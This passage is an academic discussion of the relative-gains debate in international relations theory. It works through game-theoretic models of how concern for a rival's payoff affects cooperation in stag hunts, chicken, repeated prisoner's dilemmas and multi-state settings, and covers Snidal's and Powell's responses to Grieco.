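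Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that each state strives to be the most powerful in the system and to stop any other from becoming so, which goes beyond trying not to fall behind. He started from five assumptions: the system is anarchic, every state has some capacity to attack, none can be certain of another's intentions, survival is their most basic motive, and they think strategically about how to survive. He concluded that states fear one another, rely on themselves and try to maximise their relative power.

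Mearsheimer placed himself closer to Waltz than to Hans Morgenthau, an earlier realist who thought that states have a will to power. Yet Grieco cited Waltz for the view that not all states seek to maximise power. Mearsheimer and Grieco both assume that states want to survive, but they draw different conclusions from this. Mearsheimer's state relies on strength to keep it safe, so it always has reason to seek more. Grieco's state, a defensive positionalist, may stop once it is secure, since a bid for dominance can drive other states to combine against it. Grieco's state should be content with a deal that splits the gains equally, while Mearsheimer's would sign only if it could not get a larger share. The formula's single k rewards a lead as much as it penalises a deficit, so the formula describes Mearsheimer's state better than Grieco's.

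Grieco and Mearsheimer also differed over institutions. Grieco thought that a well-designed agreement could limit gaps in gains and give the disadvantaged partner a way to complain. Mearsheimer held that institutions reflect the distribution of power and matter only at the margins, although he accepted that states frequently cooperate. Keohane and Martin asked why governments would then invest so much in institutions. Realist theory assumes that states are rational, so realists could not easily answer that policymakers were deluded about the value of institutions.

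Much of Mearsheimer's argument depends on his assumption that states cannot be certain of each other's intentions. But this is as true of Canada and the United States as it was of the United States and the Soviet Union. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, argues that the assumptions about uncertainty, survival and rationality are either untenable or too weak to support his conclusions, largely because Mearsheimer treats national survival as an absolute goal. A government that weighs survival against other goals would accept a very small risk for a large gain in wealth, as a state with a low k does. Mearsheimer himself wrote that the intensity of security competition varies from case to case, but neither anarchy alone nor his five assumptions can explain why.

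## How weighting a rival's payoff changes the game

A small concern for relative gains leaves some games as they were and ruins others. How much concern it takes depends on the payoffs, and the sums are easier with a single weight on the rival's payoff than with Grieco's k. Collecting the terms of U = V − k(W − V) gives (1 + k)V − kW. Dividing by 1 + k shrinks every value in the same proportion, so it doesn't alter which outcome a state prefers, and it leaves

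U = V − rW, where r = k/(1 + k).

The relative-gains weight r is the amount of its own payoff that a state would give up to deprive its rival of one unit. At r = 0 the state ignores its rival's payoff. At r = 1 it would give up a whole unit to deprive its rival of one, and two such states are in a zero-sum contest. A k of 0.2 corresponds to an r of 1/6, and a k of 5 to an r of 5/6. However large k becomes, r stays below 1.

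Michael Taylor had already studied such players in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), a revision of a 1976 book. In what he called Games of Difference, each player tries to maximize a weighted average of its own payoff, V, and its lead over the other player, V − W. If the weight on its own payoff is λ, the average is λV + (1 − λ)(V − W), which simplifies to V − (1 − λ)W, so Taylor's λ is 1 − r. Taylor was examining Thomas Hobbes's argument that people need a state, and he read Hobbes as holding that people want to have more of the things they desire than others have. He also feared that the pursuit of superiority was particularly important in relations between states.

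Taylor also pointed out that this utility requires each player to measure the other's payoffs on the same scale as its own, which he called a strong assumption. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an analyst could double all of B's numbers without changing either side's choice. The doubling matters once A subtracts a fraction of B's payoff from its own. In the opening deal, A might worry only half as much about a unit gained by B as about the same unit gained by another rival. A would then treat B's gain as 2 and sign at any r below 1. Misjudging the scale leads to the same wrong predictions as misjudging r.

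### The four payoffs

In a symmetric game where both states have the same r, each outcome changes in value for A as follows:

| Outcome | A receives | B receives | Worth to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | R | R | R′ = (1 − r)R |
| Both defect | P | P | P′ = (1 − r)P |
| A defects alone | T | S | T′ = T − rS |
| A cooperates alone | S | T | S′ = S − rT |

If B cooperates, A's advantage from defecting changes from T − R to T′ − R′, which equals (T − R) + r(R − S). The added term is r times what B loses when A exploits it, so A counts part of B's loss as its own gain. If B defects, A's advantage from defecting too changes from P − S to (P − S) + r(T − P), because A also values denying B the benefit of exploiting it. R is larger than S and T is larger than P in all four symmetric games described earlier, so a higher r makes defection more attractive in each of them, whatever B does.

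In any cell, the two states' values add up to 1 − r times their original total. At r = 0.5, the combined value of every agreement is halved, even if neither state cheats.

Only differences between payoffs enter these expressions. Raising all of B's payoffs by the same amount lowers A's value for every outcome equally, so it does not change A's choice. Stephen Majeski's *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* (2004) simulated repeated games between strong and weak states. One version gave strong states a higher payoff in every cell, by 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma. A weak state with a positive r would value every outcome less because of that advantage, but it would play exactly as it would against an equal. The weight r therefore applies to what an agreement adds to a gap, and a large existing gap does not by itself discourage cooperation. A realist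 who thinks it does needs a different formula, or a reason why r rises with the gap.

### Stag hunts and chicken

In a stag hunt, R is larger than T, so a state that trusts its partner has no reason to cheat. This stops being true when r(R − S) exceeds R − T, that is, when

r > (R − T)/(R − S).

With the earlier payoffs (T = 3, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0), which are only illustrations, the threshold is 1/4. Cheating a cooperative partner costs A 1 unit and costs the partner 4, so A breaks even when it values the partner's loss at a quarter of its own gain. At r = 0.5 the game is:

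| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1.5, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1.5 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, because each side now does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

Below the threshold, the game is still a stag hunt, but cooperation requires more trust. A should cooperate only if it thinks the probability that B will cooperate is above (2 + r)/(3 − 3r). That is 67 per cent at r = 0, 78 per cent at r = 0.1, 92 per cent at r = 0.2 and 100 per cent at r = 0.25. A government may therefore decide that it cannot be sure enough of its rival well before r reaches the threshold.

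One such state is enough to prevent cooperation in the stag hunt. If A's r is above 1/4 and B's is 0, A defects, and B, expecting this, defects too. B gives no weight to A's payoff and would have cooperated with a partner like itself.

The threshold of 1/4 depends on these particular payoffs. A stag hunt that Majeski used happens to have the same threshold, with payoffs of 1 for joint cooperation, 0 for cheating, −1 for joint defection and −3 for cooperating alone. He also used a version that he called Assurance, in which a state does worse by cheating a cooperative partner (−2) than under joint defection (0), and there the threshold is 3/4. A concern for relative gains does most harm to cooperation where cheating lowers the cheater's payoff a little and its victim's a lot. The railway to Seistan could have been such a case. If Britain counted Russia's worsened position as a benefit, it might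 have built the line even if the line was not quite worth its price.

In chicken, a state that expects its rival to stand firm does better to yield. Yielding saves A the difference between S and P, but it gives B the difference between T and P. A stops being willing to yield when

r > (S − P)/(T − P).

With T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, chicken becomes a prisoner's dilemma once r, the weight on the rival's payoff, passes 1/3. Majeski's numbers for chicken give the same threshold. At r = 0.5, the payoffs become T′ = 3, R′ = 1.5, P′ = 0.5 and S′ = 0, which is the order of a prisoner's dilemma. Each driver now prefers a crash to being the only one who swerves. Taylor likewise found that chicken turns into a prisoner's dilemma when the players give enough weight to superiority.

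The threshold depends heavily on how bad the crash is. If joint defection is a nuclear war that each side values at −100, and the other payoffs are unchanged, the threshold rises to 102/104, or about 0.98. Washington and Moscow could therefore have cared a great deal about relative gains in October 1962 and still have preferred backing down to war.

Caring about relative gains can also benefit a player in chicken, though not in a stag hunt. If A's r is above 1/3 and B knows this, B expects A to stand firm. If B's own r is 0, it yields, and A gets its best outcome. Each side therefore has a motive to exaggerate its hostility to the other's success, so a government's statements about a rival's gains are poor evidence of its r.

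### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma is still a prisoner's dilemma at every r below 1. Defection is still each state's best choice, now by a wider margin, and joint cooperation, worth (1 − r)R to each state, is still better than joint defection, worth (1 − r)P. Taylor proved this for Games of Difference and called the new game a more severe prisoner's dilemma, because each state gains more by defecting from joint cooperation.

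Greater severity shows up in how patient the states must be when the game repeats. Putting the new payoffs into the condition for the trigger strategy gives

δ ≥ [T − R + r(R − S)]/[T − P + r(P − S)].

For T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the discount factor needed is (2 + 3r)/(4 + r). It is 0.50 at r = 0 and 0.78 at r = 0.5. At r = 1 it reaches 1, so a government that discounts the future at all would not keep the agreement. The government in the earlier example, whose discount factor is 0.72, would keep it up to an r of about 0.39.

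Taylor derived a second condition for partners who play tit for tat, because a state can then cheat every other round. With these payoffs the threshold is (2 + 3r)/(3 + 2r), which rises from 0.67 at r = 0 to 0.88 at r = 0.5.

The institutionalists' remedies still work on a state with a positive r, but less well. If B takes two rounds to notice cheating, a state with an r of 0.5 needs a discount factor of at least 0.88 to keep cooperating under the trigger strategy. An inspectorate that cut the delay to one round would lower this minimum to 0.78. For a state with no concern for relative gains, the same inspectorate would lower it from 0.71 to 0.50.

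In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) concluded that relative gains impede cooperation between two states and provide an important justification for treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. His conversion of other games into prisoner's dilemmas fits the arithmetic above. But he also argued that the pursuit of relative gains matters much less if the original game, counted in absolute gains, is not a prisoner's dilemma.

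Comparing the discount factors that the trigger strategy requires gives some idea of how much less. The payoffs are the illustrative ones used so far:

| r | Started as a prisoner's dilemma | Started as a stag hunt | Started as chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Still a stag hunt | Still chicken |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | No temptation yet | Still chicken |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
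| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At r = 0.5, two states that began in a stag hunt need only as much patience to sustain cooperation as two states in the original prisoner's dilemma with no concern for relative gains. This supports Snidal's claim, but at r = 0.75 most of the difference between the games has disappeared, so the claim is safest when concern is moderate. It is also safer for states that will meet again. In a single encounter, concern for relative gains can prevent cooperation in the stag hunt, where two trusting states could cooperate until r passed 1/4, but in the prisoner's dilemma they would defect even without that concern.

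Snidal's distinction matters more if prisoner's dilemmas are a minority of cases. Majeski notes that Axelrod and Keohane thought stag hunt, chicken and deadlock were the predominant games in international relations. It is hard to tell which game governments started in, however, because an observer sees only how they rank the outcomes after taking their rivals into account. Two governments that both rank them T, R, P, S may have started in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt that an r above 1/4 turned into one. Fearon quotes Snidal's remark that choosing among such structures "poses a tough problem at the foundations of IR theory". The answer affects policy. If the game was originally a stag hunt, a small reduction in r, for example from a military balance that makes the rival's gains less frightening, could completely remove the temptation to cheat. If it was originally a prisoner's dilemma,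 the states would still need some way to punish cheating even if r fell to 0.

### Deadlock and unequal gains

A concern for relative gains can make states cheat on an equal bargain, but while r is below 1 it cannot make them prefer joint defection to joint cooperation, so none of these games becomes a deadlock. In a symmetric game, joint cooperation gives both states R and joint defection gives both P. Subtracting r times the rival's payoff shrinks both values in the same proportion, so a state that preferred R to P still does. At r = 1 it is indifferent between them.

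Grieco's "amended deadlock" therefore depends on a gap in what the two sides get from cooperating. Suppose an agreement gives a state a gain of v and its rival a gain of w, compared with having no agreement. It is worth v − rw to the state, which refuses when

r > v/w.

A state's threshold is its own gain divided by its rival's, v/w. For the opening deal it is 1/2, which matches the k of 1 found earlier. A state that gains at least as much as its rival never refuses for this reason, because its threshold is then at least 1. If the two states also expect cheating, a state that would accept the terms may still be too impatient to keep them.

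The gains have to run from what would happen without an agreement, which is easy to get wrong in a coordination game. Suppose A and B are again choosing between two technical standards, but this time a failure to agree leaves each of them with 1:

| | B adopts standard 1 | B adopts standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts standard 1 | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A adopts standard 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

A state that accepts its less favoured standard gains 2 over no agreement, while its rival gains 3. The threshold for r is the ratio of these gains, 2/3, rather than the ratio of the total payoffs, 3/4. In the earlier version, where the payoffs were 4 and 2 for agreement and 0 for failure, the threshold was 1/2. Above the threshold, each state sticks to its own standard even if it is certain that the other will never change, so they deadlock. An existing agreement also stops being self-enforcing, because the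 state using its less favoured standard would rather return to incompatible equipment.

In theory, a fair lottery solves this problem. At r = 0.8, a state gets 1.6 from its favoured standard, −0.2 from the other and 0.2 from failure to coordinate. A coin toss between the standards is worth 0.7 on average, so both states would agree to it. But the loser would then want to break its word, so a coordination problem that needed no enforcement would now also involve a risk of cheating.

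Even when r is well below 2/3, concern about relative gains makes states bargain harder. Suppose A must either accept standard 2 or insist on standard 1 and risk failure. A does better by insisting if it thinks the chance that B will give way is above (2 − 3r)/(3 − 2r). This threshold is two thirds at r = 0 and a quarter at r = 0.5. As r rises, A prefers its own standard more strongly because standard 2 puts B ahead. A also has less to fear from failure, which leaves them level.

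This may be one reason scholars linked the two problems. Fearon notes that Krasner, who thought coordination problems were the more common kind, and proponents of the relative-gains argument cited each other in support, a link Fearon considered dubious. A state with an r of 0 may hold out just as a state that minds being behind does. The difference would appear if an equal split replaced both states' favoured terms, because that would satisfy a state that only minds being behind but not one hoping to win the bargain.

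### If states mind only falling behind

All of these results assume that a state enjoys a lead as much as it dislikes a deficit. The purely defensive formula subtracts k(W − V) only when the rival receives more. The weight r then no longer applies to every outcome, so k is the simpler measure here.

In this version the game remains a stag hunt at any k. Cheating a trusting partner is still worth 3, because the lead brings no bonus, and joint cooperation is still worth 4. But if A cooperates alone, it receives nothing while B receives 3, so the outcome is worth −3k to A. At k = 1 that is −3, and A should cooperate only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that B will, compared with 67 per cent at k = 0. At k = 5 the threshold is 94 per cent. Under Grieco's original formula, any k above 1/3 turns the same game into a prisoner's dilemma, and no assurance from B can help. Purely defensive states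 face a problem of trust, which inspection and open budgets can reduce.

In chicken, the defensive version leaves the threshold unchanged because yielding puts A behind and a crash leaves the two sides level, so the reward for leading never affects A's choice between them. Under either formula, A refuses to yield once k is above 1/2 (equivalently, once r is above 1/3). Two governments can therefore collide even if neither wants superiority, as long as each dislikes coming second strongly enough.

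Grieco's formula and the defensive version differ most in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. At k = 1, Grieco's formula raises the discount factor needed under the trigger strategy from 0.50 to 0.78, while the defensive version leaves it at 0.50. A state that cheats and is then punished is not behind in any round, so its dislike of being behind does not affect whether it gains by cheating, and the rise under Grieco's formula comes entirely from the state's pleasure in being ahead.

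Defensive states do have more to fear from trusting the wrong partner. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and A must choose between the trigger strategy and permanent defection without knowing which one B has chosen. At k = 0, the trigger strategy is better for A if A thinks there is more than a 6 per cent chance that B has chosen it too. At k = 1, that chance must be above 27 per cent. This threshold is much higher but still modest, which suggests that realists who take the word "defensive" seriously should be less gloomy about repeated dealings between equals than Grieco's formula implies. The two formulas agree on deals that favour the rival, so realists have no such reason to be less gloomy about those.

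Taylor also considered players with gentler motives. Some dislike a gap in either direction. If they weight the gap by the same coefficient k, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once k is above 0.4, because a player who exploits a partner dislikes the resulting inequality. Others value the other player's payoff positively, as a government might value an ally's prosperity, which is equivalent to a negative r. If each state adds a fraction of the other's payoff to its own, the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken when that fraction passes 1/4, and cooperation is best whatever the other does once the fraction passes 2/3. Grieco rules out valuing the other's payoff positively, because he insists that k is positive.

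Grieco thought that falling behind mattered more than moving ahead, so his states lie somewhere between the two formulas. Suppose the coefficient is 1 for falling behind and 0.2 for moving ahead. Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma then needs a discount factor of at least 0.60. The stag hunt remains a stag hunt, but A has to be 93 per cent sure that its partner will cooperate. This stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if the coefficient on moving ahead exceeds 1/3, however large the coefficient on falling behind.

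## Snidal's case: the concern weakens as states multiply

The calculations so far have involved only two states. Governments usually have several rivals, and a deal that puts A behind one of them may put it ahead of the rest. Suppose a third state, C, also has 10 units of wealth and takes no part in the opening deal. If A signs with B, A gains 2, B gains 4 and C gains nothing, which leaves A 2 units behind B and 2 units ahead of C. If A gives the two gaps equal weight, they cancel, and A signs no matter how much it cares about relative gains.

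In 1991, Snidal accepted the realists' point about two states but argued that concern about relative gains is generally "even more attenuated" when there are more than two competitors. When a state compares itself with several others, each partner's gain matters less, and a state that stays out of agreements falls behind the states that make them. He concluded that relative gains could not support the realist critique of cooperation theory, though they might shape the pattern of cooperation when a few states are central.

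### Each rival counts for less

To extend the weight r to several rivals, suppose that A cares about their average gain. In a world of n states, A has n − 1 rivals, and each carries a weight of r/(n − 1). If A gains v from an agreement, its partner gains w and everyone else gains nothing, the agreement is worth v − rw/(n − 1) to A, which refuses when

r > (n − 1)v/w.

In a deal more lopsided than the opening one, A gains 1 and B gains 3. A refuses if r is above (n − 1)/3, which is 1/3 with two states and 2/3 with three. With four or more states, A never refuses, because r cannot exceed 1.

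The temptation to cheat shrinks in the same way. If A and B play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, what A does to B has no effect on the payoffs that other states earn elsewhere, so only the smaller weight on B's payoff matters. Two partners in a world of three states behave like two states alone in the world with half the concern. With the payoffs used before (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the trigger strategy requires these discount factors:

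| Number of states | A refuses the 1-and-3 deal if r is above | Discount factor needed at r = 0.5 | Discount factor needed at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 4 | Never | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 6 | Never | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 11 | Never | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The last column describes states that care only about relative gains, the subject of Snidal's other 1991 article, *International Cooperation among Relative Gains Maximizers*. Two such states alone could not sustain cooperation, but once there is a third, any two can with a discount factor of 0.78.

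Most of the drop in the weight on a partner's gains comes from adding a third state. Going from two states to three halves that weight, while going from ten to eleven reduces it by only a tenth.

### Staying out

These thresholds assume that there is no deal if A refuses. But in a world of three states, B can take the same offer to C. Signing the 1-and-3 deal is worth 1 − 1.5r to A. If A refuses and C signs instead, A gains nothing while its rivals gain 3 and 1, which is worth −2r to A. Signing is better at every r. B gains 3 either way, and refusing would let C move ahead of A too, so concern for relative gains is now a reason to sign. A state that minds only falling behind would also sign, since signing is worth 1 − k to it and refusing is worth −2k.

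A can hold B back only if B has no good substitute for A. Suppose B and C could gain a total of x from a deal with each other. A refuses only if r is above 2/(3 − x). If x is 0, this is the earlier threshold of 2/3. If x is 1, the threshold is 1 and A always signs. The deal between A and B creates 4 units in total, so A has no reason to refuse if B's substitute deal is worth at least a quarter as much.

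*Which Synthesis?* (Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi 2010) examines Austria and Prussia between 1763 and 1795, rivals intensely concerned with their power positions even by the standards of the time. They divided Poland with Russia but failed to divide several German territories they wanted. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi attribute outcomes like these to compensation and to whether each side could rely on the other to deliver it. It may also have mattered that Poland, the loser, was not a party to the agreement, and that a power that held back would have fallen behind. Russia and Prussia carried out the second partition in 1793 without Austria, which gained no land from it, and Austria joined the third in 1795.

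### Grieco's objection

In 1993 Snidal answered Grieco's complaint that he had assumed the realist argument away. He offered an additional proof, which he said showed that his central result did not depend on the assumptions that troubled Grieco. Like Powell, he also described his work as contributing to a theory that draws on both realism and neoliberalism. Grieco and colleagues were thus closer to agreeing that concern about relative gains varies than to agreeing on why.

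The 1-and-3 deal gives some idea of which assumptions matter. An obvious one to doubt is the averaging. A government may not worry less about one enemy because it has acquired another, and if it adds its worries together, each rival counts in full however many there are. It also matters whether a lead over an outsider makes up for falling behind a partner. In Grieco's formula it does, and in the purely defensive version it doesn't. Combining these possibilities gives four versions of the concern. The table shows how high k must be before A refuses:

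| Number of states | Leads count, gaps averaged | Leads count, gaps added | Only deficits count, gaps averaged | Only deficits count, gaps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Never | Never | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | Never | Never | 3 | 0.5 |

Under Grieco's formula, adding the gaps makes little difference. With four states, A is 2 units behind B and 1 unit ahead of each of the two outsiders, so the gaps still cancel. The number of states becomes irrelevant only if A ignores its leads and counts each gap behind a rival in full. Someone who reads "defensive positionalism" strictly could hold that view, but would also have to accept the defensive formula's more optimistic result for repeated dealings between equals.

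Even if A averages its rivals' gains, adding states makes no difference when they all gain as much as B. Suppose a treaty has fifty members, A gains 1 and each of the others gains 3. The average gain of A's rivals is 3, and if the treaty would collapse without A, then A refuses at any r above 1/3, as it would with a single partner. Additional states weaken the concern when they gain nothing. Some benefits, such as those from cutting carbon emissions, also reach states that never signed. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi cite Grundig (2006) as finding that relative-gains concerns make cooperation harder on problems like climate change than in trade, where members can keep the benefits from outsiders.

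### When states multiply by breaking up

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, objected to two assumptions he found implicit in the argument that the concern weakens as states multiply. He argued that states compare percentage gains, whereas earlier work had compared absolute amounts, and that new states now appear because existing ones break up. After changing both assumptions, he showed that concern about relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states rises.

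In the opening deal, A and B each have 10 units, and the deal raises A's wealth by 20 per cent and B's by 40 per cent, so A refuses if r is above 1/2. Suppose B breaks into two states of 5 units each, and A makes a deal of half the size with one of them, so that A gains 1 unit and its partner gains 2. In units, A's two rivals gain an average of 1, so A signs at any r below 1. In percentages, A gains 10 per cent, its partner gains 40 per cent and the other new state gains nothing. The rivals' average gain is 20 per cent, so A again refuses if r is above 1/2.

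The break-up halves the weight on A's partner, but the smaller deal also halves A's own percentage gain. The partner's gain stays at 40 per cent because the partner is half as large. The two effects cancel exactly in this example, but they need not always do so, and the result also depends on which state breaks up. If C splits and B stays whole, A has three rivals instead of two, and its weight on B falls from a half to a third. The weight probably should not fall, however, since the two halves of C together are no stronger than C was. If A gave each half of C half of C's old weight, the split would change nothing.

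Mosher used his model to make predictions about break-ups such as the Soviet Union's and mergers such as the European Union. The same issue affects Grieco's evidence from the Tokyo Round, where the European Community had nine members but negotiated as one party. If the American government compared itself with nine separate states, it would have had less to fear from any one of them than if it saw a single bloc with an economy about the size of its own.

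Percentage gains are a poor guide when partners differ greatly in size. If a treaty brought the United States and Iceland a billion dollars each, Iceland's economy would grow by about 3 per cent and the American economy by a few thousandths of one per cent. It is hard to imagine the United States refusing for that reason. Weighting each rival by its size avoids this problem, because A then compares its own growth with the growth of all its rivals taken together. Under this measure, the concern weakens as more rival power lies outside the deal, regardless of how many states hold that power.

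### Two powers, one power and rival blocs

Counting states equally is most misleading when two of them dominate. Suppose A and B have 100 units each and fifty small states share another 20. By the original calculation, A has 51 rivals and would accept the 1-and-3 deal at any r. If rivals are weighted by size, B accounts for 100 of the 120 units that A compares itself with. The deal raises A's wealth by 1 per cent and its rivals' combined wealth by 2.5 per cent, so A refuses if r is above 0.4, only slightly higher than the 1/3 threshold that applies when B is the only rival. During the Cold War, membership of the United Nations grew from 51 states to 159, but this gave neither superpower much reason to care less about the other's gains.

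With one dominant power, the answer depends on whom it fears. If it thinks nobody can catch up, its r is close to 0 and it can offer generous terms. If it sees one partner as a future challenger, it compares itself mainly with that partner, and the two-state threshold applies again. Grieco expected declining powers to be especially sensitive to a partner's gains, and a dominant power that sees its lead shrinking would fit his description.

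Smaller states in such a world may pay more attention to their neighbours than to the dominant power, which is so far ahead that a few more units make little difference. If a small state accepts a deal that gives it 1 unit and the dominant power 3, it moves ahead of its neighbours, and if it refuses, one of them may take the deal instead. Its concern for relative gains then leads it to accept very unequal terms. This reasoning fails if the small state fears that the dominant power will use its gains to coerce it.

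When many states form two rival blocs, their situation becomes more like that of two states. Suppose ten states form two blocs of five, and each state judges its position by its bloc's total wealth compared with the other's. If A makes the 1-and-3 deal with a member of the other bloc, A's bloc loses 2 units relative to the other, so A refuses if the weight it puts on relative gains is above 1/3, even though eight other states exist. If A makes the same deal with an ally, its bloc gains 4 units and the other gains none. Concern for relative gains so discourages agreements between the blocs and encourages them within each one.

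This assumes that A treats an ally's strength as its own. Grieco would not accept that without qualification, because an ally may later become an adversary. But if A doubts every state in this way, it has nine potential adversaries, which strengthens Snidal's argument that the concern is spread among them. Uncertainty about every state's intentions is therefore a weaker reason not to cooperate than fear of one particular state.

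An analyst applying Snidal's result has to know which states a government regards as rivals and how heavily it weighs each one. Defence plans and intelligence priorities can provide some evidence of this without relying on which deals the government has refused.

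## Powell's case: the concern comes from the usability of force

Grieco's k measures how much a state minds another's gain but doesn't explain why it minds, and the same is true of the share of k that Snidal's argument leaves for each rival. The model in Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) has no such weight. Its states try only to do as well as they can for themselves, as Keohane's do, but the constraints they face vary, above all how much they would lose by using force. When those losses are small enough for fighting to be worthwhile, a state has to expect that its partner may use a larger gain against it, and some profitable agreements become impossible. The same agreements become possible when the losses are too large. Many of the differences between institutionalism and neorealism then become special cases of one model.

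The method comes from economics. Miller, in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, recounts the comparison with firms. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has many competitors or none. A wheat farmer sells at the market price because nobody will pay more, while a monopolist can raise the price by holding back output. Their prices differ because they face different markets, not because the monopolist likes money more.

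### The opening deal with an option to attack

The opening deal can show how a constraint produces the concern. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Powell. A and B each hold 10 units, and each cares only about how many it ends up with. A first decides whether to sign the deal, which brings A 2 units and B 4. Each side then decides whether to attack. War costs each side c units, and the winner takes everything the two hold. If they are equally wealthy, each has a 0.5 chance of winning, and a lead of 2 units raises the leader's chance to 0.7.

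A has to work backwards from the second decision. If it refuses the deal, both sides have 10. An attacker would expect half of 20, minus c, which is less than the 10 it already has, so neither side attacks. If A signs, A has 12 and B has 14, or 26 in total. B would expect 0.7 × 26 − c, or 18.2 − c, from attacking, so it attacks if c is below 4.2. A would expect only 7.8 − c, which is less than the 12 it already has, so it would not attack.

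A wants the same thing whatever the value of c, but its first decision depends on whether c is above 4.2. If c is above 4.2, signing leaves A with 12 and refusing leaves it with 10, so A signs. If c is below 4.2, signing leads to a war that leaves A with 7.8 − c on average, so A refuses. Signing would leave A 2 units better off with c at 4.3, and 6.3 units worse off on average with c at 4.1.

No war takes place in either case. An observer would see a state at peace turning down 2 free units and might conclude that it resented its neighbour's success.

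A's refusal also hurts B, which ends with 10 instead of 14. B would willingly promise not to attack, but once it had its 4 units it would gain by attacking, and no authority could enforce the promise. This is a commitment problem, meaning that a state cannot bind itself not to exploit later the power an agreement gives it. B would therefore benefit from raising its own cost of fighting. If it could raise that cost from 3 to 5, say by pulling its troops back from the border, A would sign and B would gain 4. An equal split of 3 units each would also remove the danger, though whether the two sides could agree on one depends on bargaining.

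The institutionalists' remedies for cheating do not solve this problem. B can comply fully with the deal and still ruin A afterwards, so inspectors would find no breach to report. Repetition is no more reliable, because a trigger strategy deters cheating only if the victim survives to retaliate. Miller points out that the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once one player can destroy the other. In the earlier repeated game, joint cooperation gave each player 3 a round. If a successful attack left the attacker with 3 or more in every later round, the prospect of future cooperation could not deter it, whatever the discount factor.

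### How much a lead has to help

The threshold of 4.2 depends on the gap between B's chance of winning and its share of the wealth. After the deal, B holds 14 of the 26 units, about 54 per cent, but has a 70 per cent chance of winning all of them. The difference, about 16 per cent of 26, is 4.2. If B's chance of winning only matched its share, it would never attack, however cheap the war. The threshold changes quickly with the odds:

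| B's chance of winning with a lead of 2 | B attacks if fighting costs it less than |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 12 |

Where forts and minefields favour the defender, a lead of 2 units might raise B's chance of winning a war only to 0.55, and A could sign unless the cost of war were close to zero. Where a small lead makes a decisive attack possible, A has to refuse even when war is costly.

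A state must also turn its wealth into weapons before it can use that wealth to win a war. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains that a state can spend a surplus on schools and health care or on military technology. If B must spend 2 units on arms to get its 0.7 chance of winning, it has 12 left and the prize shrinks to 24. B's expected payoff from arming and attacking is then 16.8 − c, compared with 14 from staying at peace, so B attacks only if c is below 2.8.

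A can also respond to B's arming. With c at 2, B would arm and attack if A did nothing. But if A can see B arming and spend 2 units to even the odds, B ends up with 12 and no military advantage, so it does better not to arm. Both sides then keep their gains, and A can sign even though c is fairly low. This depends on A noticing in time. If A had to spend the 2 units in advance, it would be back at 10 and gain nothing from the deal.

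### An effect to be explained

An analyst who knew nothing about the option to attack could still fit Grieco's formula to what A does. The table gives the k that would make the formula match what A can expect from the opening deal, and from a reversed deal that gives A 4 units and B 2. It uses the first version of the illustration, in which a lead raises the odds without any spending on arms:

| Cost of fighting | Value to A of gaining 2 while B gains 4 | Implied k | Value to A of gaining 4 while B gains 2 | Implied k |
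|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.2 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −4.2 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | −5.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −6.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A's goal is the same in every row, but the implied k runs from 0 to 4.1, so no single coefficient could describe A. A appears to mind falling behind more than it enjoys being ahead, as Grieco believed states do. Here the asymmetry comes from the cost of fighting, which makes an attack on A more harmful to A and A's own attack less rewarding. As long as attacking is worthwhile, the implied k for falling behind rises with that cost, because A bears it too. Once attacking is no longer worthwhile, the implied k drops to 0.

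Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, a review of two collections of essays on neorealism, argued that Grieco's formula can be read as a reduced form, meaning a formula that summarises the outcome of a fuller model without the steps. A utility function with one term for absolute gains and another for relative gains may then be right for one model and wrong for the next, but Powell thought Grieco was claiming that it was right for all of them. Miller puts the essay's lesson more bluntly, saying that scholars mistook an effect for a cause. Scholars can still say that states care about relative gains, but they have to explain how much a state cares.

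The same essay separates preferences over outcomes from preferences over actions. A always prefers having 12 units to having 10, but whether it prefers signing to refusing depends on what it expects B to do next. Powell suggested that scholars had blurred the two partly because Jervis and Keohane both concentrated on the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of that game, defecting is best whatever the other side does, so anyone who knows a state's preferences over outcomes can infer its action. He also warned against pushing the distinction too hard, because an outcome in one game may be a choice of policy in a larger one. For example, the opening deal of 12 and 14 was the final outcome in the matrix games, but in this illustration B goes on to consider war.

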